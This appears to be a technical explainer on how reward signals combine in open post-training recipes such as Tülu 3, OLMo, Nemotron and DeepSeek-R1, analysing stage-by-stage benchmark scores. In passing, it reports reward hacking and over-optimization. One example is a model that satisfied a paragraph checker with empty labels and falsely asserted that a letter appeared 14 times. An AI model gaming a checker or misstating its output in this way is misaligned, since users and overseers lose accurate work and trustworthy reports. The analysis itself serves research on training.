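# Blended rewards in open post-training recipes: what Tülu 3, OLMo, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 show about how training signals interact

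## The stages of training and what each open release discloses

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text, and it aims to make the model useful, accurate and safe. Before post-training, a model only continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such a model follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers turn the model into an assistant using several training signals: example answers, comparisons between answers, programs that check whether an answer is right, and small extra rewards for qualities such as format, language or safety.

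The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish few details of how they train them, but a few other developers have published many. The Allen Institute for AI has released Tülu 3 and the OLMo models, NVIDIA has released the Nemotron models, and DeepSeek has described how it trained DeepSeek-R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning. These recipes let readers study how several training signals interact in one model, and how much of the finished model's behavior they could have predicted from those signals.

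### Imitation and comparison

Supervised finetuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without showing it worse answers to avoid. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 939,344 prompts for this stage, including questions from real users, mathematics problems generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and harmful requests that the model should learn to refuse.

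Comparisons fill that gap. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or machine judgments to give an answer a score. In the standard version it learns from pairs in which a judge preferred one answer to the other, and the difference between the two scores gives the probability of that preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one answer leads by 2 points, its probability is about 88%. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

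A language model can grade another model's answers in place of a person, and is then called an LLM judge. The LLM judge for Tülu 3 was GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. NVIDIA goes further and trains a generative reward model, a language model that does the judging.

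Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It maximizes

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy. Set beside the previous formula, this has the same shape, with a log-ratio of probabilities standing where the score stood. The model in training thus doubles as its own reward model, and a preferred answer gains "score" as the model becomes likelier to write it than the reference was. Lambert and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, since human and machine judges both lean toward longer answers. They preferred DPO to reinforcement learning against a reward model mainly on cost: about 4 hours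 on one machine against 28 hours on two, for similar average scores.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

DPO in its usual form works from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training, a scorer grades each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

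Training maximizes the average reward of the model's own answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures that movement as the average, over the model's answers, of the log of the ratio between the model's probability of writing the answer and the reference model's. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point.

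In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes $r$. For Tülu 3, the program gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On mathematics problems it compared the final number with the known solution, and on instruction-following prompts it checked constraints such as a requirement to write exactly three paragraphs. An answer that reached the length limit without ending also received a penalty of 10. This penalty is an auxiliary reward, meaning a reward or penalty added to the main one. The final runs used $\beta = 0.05$ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

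Optimizing a model for any reward can cause two characteristic problems. Over-optimization means raising the reward so far that other measures of quality fall. Lambert and colleagues saw this when they lowered $\beta$, as models that drifted further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across the test suite. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting its flaws without doing what its designers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that longer exposure to preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so the developers used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage.

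An update also needs a baseline, since a reward of 10 means little on a question that the model always gets right. The advantage is how much better an answer scored than that baseline, and it is the number that drives the update. For Tülu 3 a second network, the value model, estimated the baseline, following an older algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network and compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

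$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled $G = 16$ answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

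DeepSeek also kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Because the reference moves, the penalty slows the model's drift but does not keep it close to where training began.

### Two ways of blending rewards

A blended reward is a training signal that combines several rewards, and developers build one in two quite different ways.

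Developers can add rewards together on a single answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first experimental model, on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between designated tags. For R1, DeepSeek added a third term, the share of words in the right language within the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer). The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) include finer penalties for length. In the run on constraint tasks, a failed answer can lose up to 0.25 of its reward once it passes 32,768 tokens. In the run on tool use, a penalty of up to 0.1 for overlong reasoning is subtracted from the advantage instead.

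Developers can also give different prompts different rewards within one run. The Tülu 3 run mixed 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, 7,500 harder ones and 14,973 prompts with checkable constraints, and each type had its own verifier. NVIDIA did this on a larger scale, training its models on mathematics, coding, software engineering, search, chat and other tasks at the same time (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

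When several rewards are added together to score one answer, a gain in one can offset a loss in another, and the coefficients determine how much gain is needed. That tradeoff doesn't arise within an answer if each reward applies to different prompts. The rewards then compete only through the parameters they all change, and the share of prompts given to each reward largely determines its influence, as a coefficient would in a sum.

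DeepSeek-R1 uses both methods. According to the paper, in the last reinforcement learning stage reasoning prompts get rule-based rewards, general prompts get a reward model's score for either helpfulness or safety, depending on the dataset they came from, and both get a language reward. The printed formula obscures this because it adds the reasoning, general and language rewards as if every answer received all three.

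Some newer recipes add a stage that gives the student model no direct reward. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the developer first trains several specialist models, then trains one student to match them on text that the student itself generates. NVIDIA rebuilt its pipeline around this method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one such stage is split 30% to an alignment teacher, 20% to each of three vision and video teachers, and 10% to the student itself as an anchor. Each token's advantage comes from the difference between the student and its teacher, without a verifier, so the original rewards affect the student only through their effect on the teachers.

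### What a reader can find out from each release

A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, including untested ones. Developers, evaluators and regulators would like to infer dispositions from the training signal because it acted on the model throughout training, whereas tests cover only the prompts someone thought to write. For example, if they knew that long failed answers lost reward, they would know to check whether the model gives up early. DeepSeek writes that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization", which supports this approach, but its R1-Zero model shows that the inference can fail. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for accuracy and format, yet the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretrained model, which had learned from several languages. A reader could not have predicted the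 mixing from the reward, but might have done so from knowledge of the pretraining data.

It is therefore useful to ask how much of the whole signal a release makes public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-weight releases, which include the final model's parameters, from fully open ones, which also include data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It counts OLMo 2 as fully open. The OLMo 2 entries below are based on that classification and on Lambert's report that OLMo 2 used the Tülu 3 recipe. The Nemotron entries follow the release lists in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The DeepSeek-R1 entries follow the main text of its paper, which announces the release of models.

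| Release | Weights | Data | Reward models | Reward formulas and coefficients | Code | Checkpoints between stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B and 405B | SFT, preference and RLVR sets | One, at 8B | Printed, with KL coefficients | Training and evaluation | After SFT and after DPO, at every size |
| OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes | Outside the definition of "fully open" | Tülu 3 recipe | Yes | Yes |
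| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B, in several variants | Pretraining through reinforcement learning | None on the release list | In the open reinforcement learning code | Training, data processing and evaluation, plus logs | Every stage |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models | Two versions, one with Nano and a newer one with Super | No separate entry | The release itself | No separate entry | No separate entry | None listed |
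| Nemotron 3 family (Nano and Super) | Base and final | Much of it, with SFT data and reinforcement learning data or environments | The two in the row above | Scoring rules within the released environments | Recipes and open-source training software | None listed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1 series and smaller distilled models | Described, not announced for release | Described, not announced for release | Printed, without the reward models' score scales | Not announced for release | Three named, not announced for release |

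DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, and Ettinger and colleagues also classify a 32-billion-parameter R1 model as open-weight. DeepSeek describes the 66,000 preference pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model and the 106,000 labeled prompts used to train its safety reward model, but its announcement includes neither the pairs nor the reward models.

The missing score scales matter because they affect how much each reward influences training. For example, if the helpfulness scores of sixteen answers to a prompt spread over 5 points, helpfulness will mostly decide which answers gain, because the language reward is a proportion and can differ by at most 1 between any two answers. If the helpfulness scores spread over only 0.2 points, the language reward can decide instead. The printed formula is the same in both cases, so an outsider would need the reward model, or at least the spread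 of its scores on the training prompts, to know which blend DeepSeek used.

Lambert and colleagues used the reward model in the Tülu 3 release to initialize the value model, the network that estimates the baseline, for the final reinforcement learning run. The reward model did not score answers in that run, so treating it as part of the reward would misread the recipe. The team also saved checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on their development tests. This choice also selects for behavior, although no reward formula includes it.

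Tülu 3's developers call it fully open, which is accurate for its post-training, but they started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Ettinger and colleagues class the Llama 3 models as open-weight. A reader can therefore follow every post-training signal and still not know what the model had already learned. Partly for this reason, the Olmo 3 release includes RL-Zero, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from an open pretrained model, so that researchers can study how pretraining data affects the results.

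Nemotron's releases fall in between. They include enough for outsiders to train with. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers built a 4-billion-parameter teacher model from the public Nemotron 3 Nano SFT data and reinforcement learning prompts. They first had to enlarge the smaller SFT datasets and thin out the larger ones to match the proportions in NVIDIA's report, which left about 14 million examples. Those proportions are part of the training signal, but the downloaded datasets did not preserve them. NVIDIA's lists for Nano and Super also include no checkpoints between the pretrained model and the final one. Nano went through SFT, then RLVR, then reinforcement learning against the generative reward model, and without a checkpoint from each stage, outsiders cannot measure which one produced a given habit.

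## What each training stage gained and cost in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Outsiders can compare the training stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute for AI published the models' test scores from each stage. The institute released Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters in November 2024 and with 405 billion in January 2025. Later models score higher, but the differences between stages are still informative.

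Five measures matter most here. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. IFEval tests whether an answer obeys constraints that a program can check. On AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's, and the score is the model's win rate, corrected for length. The safety score averages several tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

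### What the Tülu 3 reward pays for

The reward was 10 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −10 for an unfinished one, on about 30,000 prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and a set of checkable instructions. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to this reward, but decided against it.

The KL coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reward, which also determines how much the KL penalty restrains the model. A correct answer earns 10, so raising the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points adds 1 point to the average reward. With the 8B model's coefficient of 0.05, that gain offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 20 per answer. Over a 400-token answer, this is 0.05 per token, so the model is on average roughly 5% likelier than the reference model to write each token it chooses. If a correct answer earned 1, the same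 gain in accuracy would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of only 2.

The penalty for unfinished answers is meant only to make the model finish, but it can also favor early guesses on problems that need long solutions. A right answer earns 10, a wrong one 0 and an unfinished one −10. Suppose a long attempt at a hard problem succeeds 40% of the time, runs past the limit 30% of the time and otherwise ends in a wrong answer. Its average reward is 4 minus 3, or 1. A quick guess that always finishes and is right 15% of the time averages 1.5. Without the penalty, the long attempt would average 4. The published scores do not show whether the penalty led to more early guessing, but comparing answer lengths on hard problems before and after RLVR would be a reasonable check.

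### Tülu 3 from stage to stage

Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The 8B average covers twelve tests and the 405B average covers ten, so the two are not comparable.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.4 → 64.4 → 64.8 | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
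| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

At 8B, DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT. It raised the average by 4.0 points, and AlpacaEval 2 accounted for 44% of that gain. GPT-4o ranked the answers for DPO, and an LLM judge also decides which answer wins on AlpacaEval 2, so we can't tell from the score how much of the increase reflects better answers and how much may reflect a closer fit to what such judges like.

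RLVR raised the 8B average by only 0.4 points. The three tests that match the rewarded prompts gained a combined 6.3 points, more than half of it on GSM8K. The other nine lost a net 1.6 points, and safety fell from 87.2 to 85.5. No reward in this stage concerned safety, so the reward formula gave no reason to expect a change in either direction.

The larger fall in safety came earlier, with DPO, possibly because of how the preference pairs were chosen. GPT-4o judged responses on four criteria, none of which directly rewards refusing a harmful request. A compliant answer could therefore beat a refusal, and DPO would then weaken refusals the model had learned from SFT examples. Testing this would require a DPO run on the same prompts with a safety criterion added to the judge's instructions.

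RLVR barely changed the 70B model. Its average score went from 75.9 after DPO to 76.0, MATH rose from 62.3 to 63.0, and safety fell from 89.0 to 88.3. GSM8K started at 93.5, which left little room for improvement, and did not change. With so little change overall, the 70B run is weak evidence about what the reward does.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), which announced the 405B model, reports that RLVR raised the model's MATH score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 at 8B and 0.7 at 70B. But DPO had first lowered the 405B score by 3.5 points, so the net improvement over SFT was 3.9. Safety fell by 2.2 points under DPO and regained 1.2 under RLVR. At 8B, however, DPO raised MATH by 10.5 points, so results from a small model are a limited guide to a recipe's effect on a large one.

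### Checkpoint selection as a training signal

Some runs beat the released 8B model on the rewarded skills, reaching 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval against its 87.6 and 82.4, but they scored lower elsewhere. Because of this over-optimization, Lambert and colleagues preferred a more balanced model.

They also chose among checkpoints by their MATH and IFEval scores, which made those two tests part of the training signal. This selection kept one version of the model and discarded the others, rather than making some answers more likely as reinforcement learning does. They would have rejected a checkpoint that refused more harmful requests but scored slightly lower on MATH.

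Selection also inflates the winning scores. If ten equally good checkpoints have measured scores that scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.5 points on average. The real inflation is probably smaller because checkpoints from a single run resemble one another, but the 8B model's IFEval gain during RLVR was only 1.3 points. The released model's MATH and IFEval scores are therefore partly a result of selection, while its GSM8K and safety scores are affected only to the extent that they correlate with those two.

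Tests that played no part in these choices are a partial remedy. During development, Lambert and colleagues held out a second suite that tested the same broad skills with different questions. It included IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints that IFEval does not contain. The constraint prompts in RLVR used the same types of constraint as IFEval, so a model could improve on IFEval by learning to satisfy only those types. The released models satisfied the unseen constraints on well under half of the prompts, compared with more than 80% on IFEval.

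The gap shows that a high IFEval score is not enough to conclude that a model follows precise instructions in general. RLVR may not be the cause, since the new constraints may be harder, and SFT and DPO also trained the model on instructions. Comparing the DPO and RLVR checkpoints on unseen constraints would settle this. If scores on those constraints barely change while IFEval rises, the reward has taught the listed constraints and little else.

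### The same recipe on a different base model

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the recipe to their own pretrained models in four sizes, using more permissively licensed data. They report that all the stages transferred easily, although OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The scores below are again for SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and each is an average of ten tests that leaves out the coding tests in the Tülu 3 suite.

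| Size | RL algorithm | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GRPO | 36.9 → 40.6 → 42.7 | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 | 50.5 → 67.1 → 70.1 | 93.2 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| 7B | PPO | 51.4 → 55.9 → 56.5 | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 | 66.9 → 73.0 → 72.3 | 94.6 → 93.7 → 93.3 |
| 13B | PPO, in three runs | 56.6 → 62.0 → 63.4 | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 | 68.6 → 80.2 → 82.6 | 94.3 → 90.3 → 89.7 |
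| 32B | GRPO | 61.7 → 68.8 → 68.8 | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 | 72.4 → 83.8 → 85.6 | 93.8 → 91.9 → 85.9 |

The main pattern from Tülu 3 8B appears again. DPO contributed most of the average gain at every size, and RLVR improved both mathematics tests. Safety fell at each of the eight transitions between stages. The constraint reward was less dependable, since the 7B model's IFEval score dropped slightly during a stage that rewarded it for satisfying constraints.

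The 32B model averaged 68.8 both before and after RLVR because a drop in safety offset gains elsewhere. The nine other tests gained 6.3 points in total, while safety lost 6.0. Without safety, the average would have risen from 66.2 to 66.9. The full average gives no reason to prefer either checkpoint, although the later one was clearly better at mathematics and the earlier one clearly safer by the suite's own measure.

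Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B models with PPO, as Tülu 3 did, but switched to GRPO for the 1B and 32B models. At 32B they used a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 16 answers per prompt. Safety scores fell more during RLVR in the GRPO models (2.3 points at 1B and 6.0 at 32B) than in the two PPO models (0.4 and 0.6). This comparison cannot isolate the effect of GRPO, because the 1B and 32B models also used a different SFT dataset and differ in size from the PPO models. Isolating it would require training the same DPO checkpoint with each algorithm.

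The 13B model went through three RLVR runs in an unplanned sequence. After the first, on the full mixture, its GSM8K and MATH scores were below those of an earlier development model, so Walsh and colleagues did a second run on GSM8K problems only and a third on MATH problems only. GSM8K rose after the second run, and both scores rose after the third. The KL coefficient was 0.1 in the first and third runs and 0.03 in the second, so the penalty was weakest in the GSM8K run. If each run measured its KL penalty from its own starting point, as is usual, the three penalties together did not keep the final model close to the DPO model.

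After disappointing test results, the team added two runs that put more reward on the corresponding problems, so the final blend depended on which tests the team watched. The safety score fell from 94.3 after SFT to 89.7, but the team added no run to address it. The published reward formula is the same for all three runs, so only the team's reasons for adding the last two explain the model's final balance of skills.

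Even this detailed account leaves some settings uncertain. For the 7B model, the description of the hyperparameter search marks a KL coefficient of 0.07 as the final choice, while the table of final settings gives 0.05. Public scripts and logs help settle such questions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the recipe's later stages and matched its DPO configuration to the institute's logged run, except for the starting model and a few bookkeeping items.

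### What the model had learned before post-training

Because OLMo 2's pretraining data is open, we can ask how much of its mathematical skill came from post-training rather than pretraining. The last part of pretraining, called mid-training, used 5–10% of the computation and included mathematics texts. Among these were the GSM8K training problems and synthetic variants with changed numbers or rewritten solutions.

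In one experiment, Walsh and colleagues briefly trained a pretrained 7B model on a mixture of 35% mathematics and 65% web text. Its score on a sample of 200 GSM8K test questions rose from 28.5 to 63.5. RLVR later added 2.5 points to the finished 7B model's score on the full test. The two gains come from different question sets and model versions, so their ratio means little, but the first is much larger. Most of the ability to solve these problems existed before RLVR.

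The overlap also makes the reward harder to interpret. During RLVR, the 7B and 13B models received GSM8K training problems whose solutions already appeared in their pretraining data. The verifier gives 10 for a correct final number whether the model worked it out or recalled it. The test questions are separate, so a higher test score still indicates some general improvement, but the reward on training problems may overstate it.

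Changes to the example answers also affected the models' habits. For the 1B and 32B models, the team removed SFT instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because it had linked them to invented cutoff dates and to answers that opened by describing the model as an AI. The team traced these habits to the example answers rather than the reward. It also kept synthetic mathematics answers only when a majority of five generated solutions agreed.

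Data that seems irrelevant can also matter. OLMo 2 was not meant to be multilingual, so the team tried removing the multilingual examples from the SFT mixture. The average score fell by about 0.5 points, and they restored the data. That loss is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so it is a useful reference for judging the other differences in these tables.

### Which differences are large enough to interpret

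Two sources of chance affect every comparison between stages. The first is the limited number of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319, MATH has 5,000 and IFEval has 541. At accuracy levels typical of the 8B model, two equally able models tested on separate random sets of questions would score within about 2.7 points of each other on GSM8K, 2 on MATH and 4.6 on IFEval 95% of the time. Successive checkpoints answer the same questions, which narrows these margins somewhat, but they remain a reasonable guide.

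By this standard, the GSM8K gains during RLVR are probably real for Tülu 3 8B (3.3 points), OLMo 2 13B (5.1) and OLMo 2 1B (9.3). The gains for OLMo 2 7B (2.5) and 32B (1.9) fall within the margin. On MATH, all four OLMo 2 gains exceed the margin, as does Tülu 3 405B's gain of 7.4 points, but Tülu 3 8B's gain of 1.7 falls just short. No IFEval change during RLVR exceeds 4.6 points in either family. Six of the seven changes are positive, so a small true gain is plausible, but a single model's IFEval result cannot support a claim about the constraint reward.

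Random variation in training adds more uncertainty, because two runs with the same settings can produce different models when the order of the data and the sampled answers differ. The OLMo 2 report gives a rare indication of the size of this effect. Three SFT runs of the 7B model, identical in every listed setting, averaged 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59, a spread of 0.38 points. The average gain from RLVR is about the same size for Tülu 3 8B (0.4), smaller for Tülu 3 70B (0.1) and only slightly larger for OLMo 2 7B (0.6). SFT variation is an imperfect guide to RLVR variation, though, and three runs give only a rough estimate of either.

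The method of aggregating the SFT loss had a larger effect. Averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, lowered the 7B model's average score from 49.76 to 48.25. That 1.5-point drop exceeds the average gain from RLVR at six of the seven sizes in the two families. The developers ran up to four random seeds for final settings, but the stage tables give one score per stage, without a range.

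RLVR lowered safety in six of the seven models, by 0.4 to 6.0 points, and only the 405B model improved. If the stage had no effect on safety, six or more falls out of seven would occur by chance about once in 16 times. The runs also share prompts, code and much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent experiments. The 6.0-point drop at 32B is too large to dismiss, but attributing the drops of 0.4 and 0.6 at 7B and 13B to the reward would need several repeated runs from the same DPO checkpoint. Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests would be just as important, because the combined score can fall by the same amount whether a model refuses too little or too much.

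## Mixing preference scores with verified correctness

The final reward for Tülu 3 came only from programs that check answers, but Lambert and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's scores would improve it. Starting from a development model that had finished DPO, they trained on only the 7,473 GSM8K training problems for about 100,000 answers, or roughly 13 passes through the set. Some runs used the verified reward alone, and others added a reward model's score for the same answer. The team tried six KL coefficients, from 0.1 to 0.001.

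The verified reward alone gave better GSM8K test results than the verified reward combined with reward model (RM) scores. Adding the scores also made the results noisier, especially the average across the whole test suite. The team advises, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM".

One possible reason is that the added scores keep changing the model on questions it already answers correctly every time. Under the verified reward alone, the advantage on such a question falls to zero, so the question stops changing the model. With the scores added, two correct answers might get rewards of 10.8 and 9.6, and training still pushes the model toward whatever the reward model rates highly. The released 8B model solved 84% of the GSM8K test after DPO, so many of the training questions were probably ones it already answered reliably. The range of the scores also matters, as it does in DeepSeek-R1's blend. If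 it exceeds 10 points here, a fluent wrong answer can get a higher reward than a correct one.

Training against a reward model had nearly matched DPO on general prompts, so a reward model was not necessarily a poor target. The problem appeared when its scores were added to a verified-correctness reward on prompts where that reward already measured what mattered.

### Preference data as a baseline

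In a second experiment on GSM8K, preference data helped when it was used to initialize the value model, which estimates the baseline. Lambert and colleagues compared starting the value model from a copy of the DPO model with starting it from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, over the same six KL coefficients. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores.

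The two results are compatible because the reward determines which answers training favors, while a baseline that depends only on the text written so far does not. Such a baseline shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount. Raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of the others by the same total, so the shift cancels on average. A better baseline therefore makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

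In Tülu 3 the value model does more than that, which may explain why its starting point mattered so much. The recipe uses generalized advantage estimation, which mixes the final reward with the value model's predictions at later tokens. With the reward $r$ arriving at the last token $T$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k} - V_t$$

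where $V_t$ is the predicted reward just before token $t$. The published setting is $\lambda = 0.95$. The reward therefore has a weight of about 36% for a token 20 places before the end, under 5% at 60 places and under 1% at 100. The value model's predictions supply the rest. For the early steps of a solution, the model learns almost entirely from whether the predicted reward rises or falls as the text goes on.

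A reward model is a plausible starting point for the value model, since it already scores text for quality. The value model then keeps training on the verified reward, which corrects its mistakes about what makes a good answer. By contrast, a reward model whose score is added to the reward stays frozen, so the policy can keep learning to exploit its mistakes.

### Over-optimization in the Tülu 3 runs

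The over-optimization that came with lower KL coefficients was clear in the value-model experiment, where average scores dropped significantly regardless of which network the value model started from. Lambert and colleagues note one exception, in the comparison of the two rewards, where the largest KL divergence went with the highest average score. The averages in that comparison were noisy, so the exception may be chance, and the case against reward-model scores depends more on GSM8K accuracy than on the averages.

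The team also trained on GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts separately, with four KL coefficients for each. Training could improve the score on the matching test in every setting. But on GSM8K and MATH, a larger KL divergence did not necessarily bring a higher verified reward. In those runs, the extra divergence risked general ability without reliably improving correctness.

Constraint prompts produced the most visible failures. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model over-optimized the checker and stopped writing meaningful content. The team prints milder examples from a run at 0.1, which it classes as not over-optimized, and some of these are odd too. Asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs, the model wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". Asked to use the letter *e* 14 times, it gave a length in one sentence and asserted in the next that the letter appeared 14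 times. (It appears 15 times.)

A program that only counts paragraphs could accept an empty answer that a reader, and most LLM judges, would reject. Verified rewards therefore sometimes need to be combined with a judgment of quality, even though adding one to the mathematics reward did not work.

### How Olmo 3 rewards four kinds of prompt

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released a year after Tülu 3, adds that judgment through separate prompts. Its reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, each with its own scorer. Of the two main models, Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly. The shares below are calculated from the prompt counts that Ettinger and colleagues report, 104,869 for Think and 171,950 for Instruct.

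| Kind of prompt | Reward | Share in Think | Share in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 | 28.8% | 37.2% |
| Code | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) | 22.0% | 11.6% |
| Instruction following | 1 if every constraint is met, otherwise 0 | 28.8% | 22.1% |
| General chat | LLM judge's score between 0 and 1 | 20.4% | 29.0% |

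The LLM judge is Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. For some chat prompts it compares the model's answer with a reference answer, and for open-ended ones it scores the answer alone. Two of the three chat sources include reference answers. If the judge lacks a reference only for prompts from the third, a collection of real user conversations called WildChat, then open-ended judging covers about 7% of the prompts for Think and 11% for Instruct.

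All four rewards share a scale from 0 to 1, but they don't influence training equally. Olmo 3's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If half the answers to a mathematics problem are right, the right answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If the judge gives every answer to a chat prompt between 0.6 and 0.8, no advantage can exceed 0.2 in size. DeepSeek's formula, which includes the division, would scale both groups' advantages to a similar size, so a judge that barely separates the answers would count as much as a clear right or wrong. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division to avoid exaggerating questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, but the change also limits the effect of small differences in the judge's scores.

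The recipe also reduces training on easy questions. For the 7B Think model, the team sampled eight answers per prompt beforehand and discarded prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. During training, it skipped any group whose rewards were all identical. The team also removed the KL penalty and reports that this led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. This result differs sharply from Tülu 3's, but the two recipes also use different algorithms, prompts and mixtures.

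### Mixed runs against single-domain runs

To see whether the mixture matters, Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B Think model that had finished SFT, trained it on instruction-following prompts only, and compared it with a run on the full mixture. In the instruction-only run, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. The mixed run reached similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval high. The team's explanation is that the judge's reward on chat prompts keeps the answers well formed.

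This supports a mixed reward, but AlpacaEval is a weak test here because, as in Tülu 3's DPO stage, LLM judges supplied both the training signal and the score. Human ratings, or simple checks for empty answers like those Tülu 3 produced, would show whether chat quality stayed high.

Single-domain runs also earned higher rewards on their own training prompts than the mixed run did, but they did no better on the tests. The team suggests that mixing may limit over-optimization and some reward hacking. A simpler possibility is that the mixed run trained less on each domain in the same number of steps, because each domain received only a fraction of the updates. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of updates per domain would separate the two explanations.

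Olmo 3's full recipe improved instruction following even on constraints it had not trained on. For the 7B Think model, reinforcement learning raised IFEval from 75.9 to 88.2 and IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, from 28.3 to 41.6. Tülu 3's scores on unseen constraints left it unclear whether its reward had taught anything beyond the constraints used in training. Olmo 3's reward evidently did, although the model's IFBench score is still less than half its IFEval score.

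### What preference tuning added before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 also learns from preferences in a separate DPO stage before reinforcement learning. No judge labeled the pairs for Think. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning because the training signal comes from the gap in quality between the two answers.

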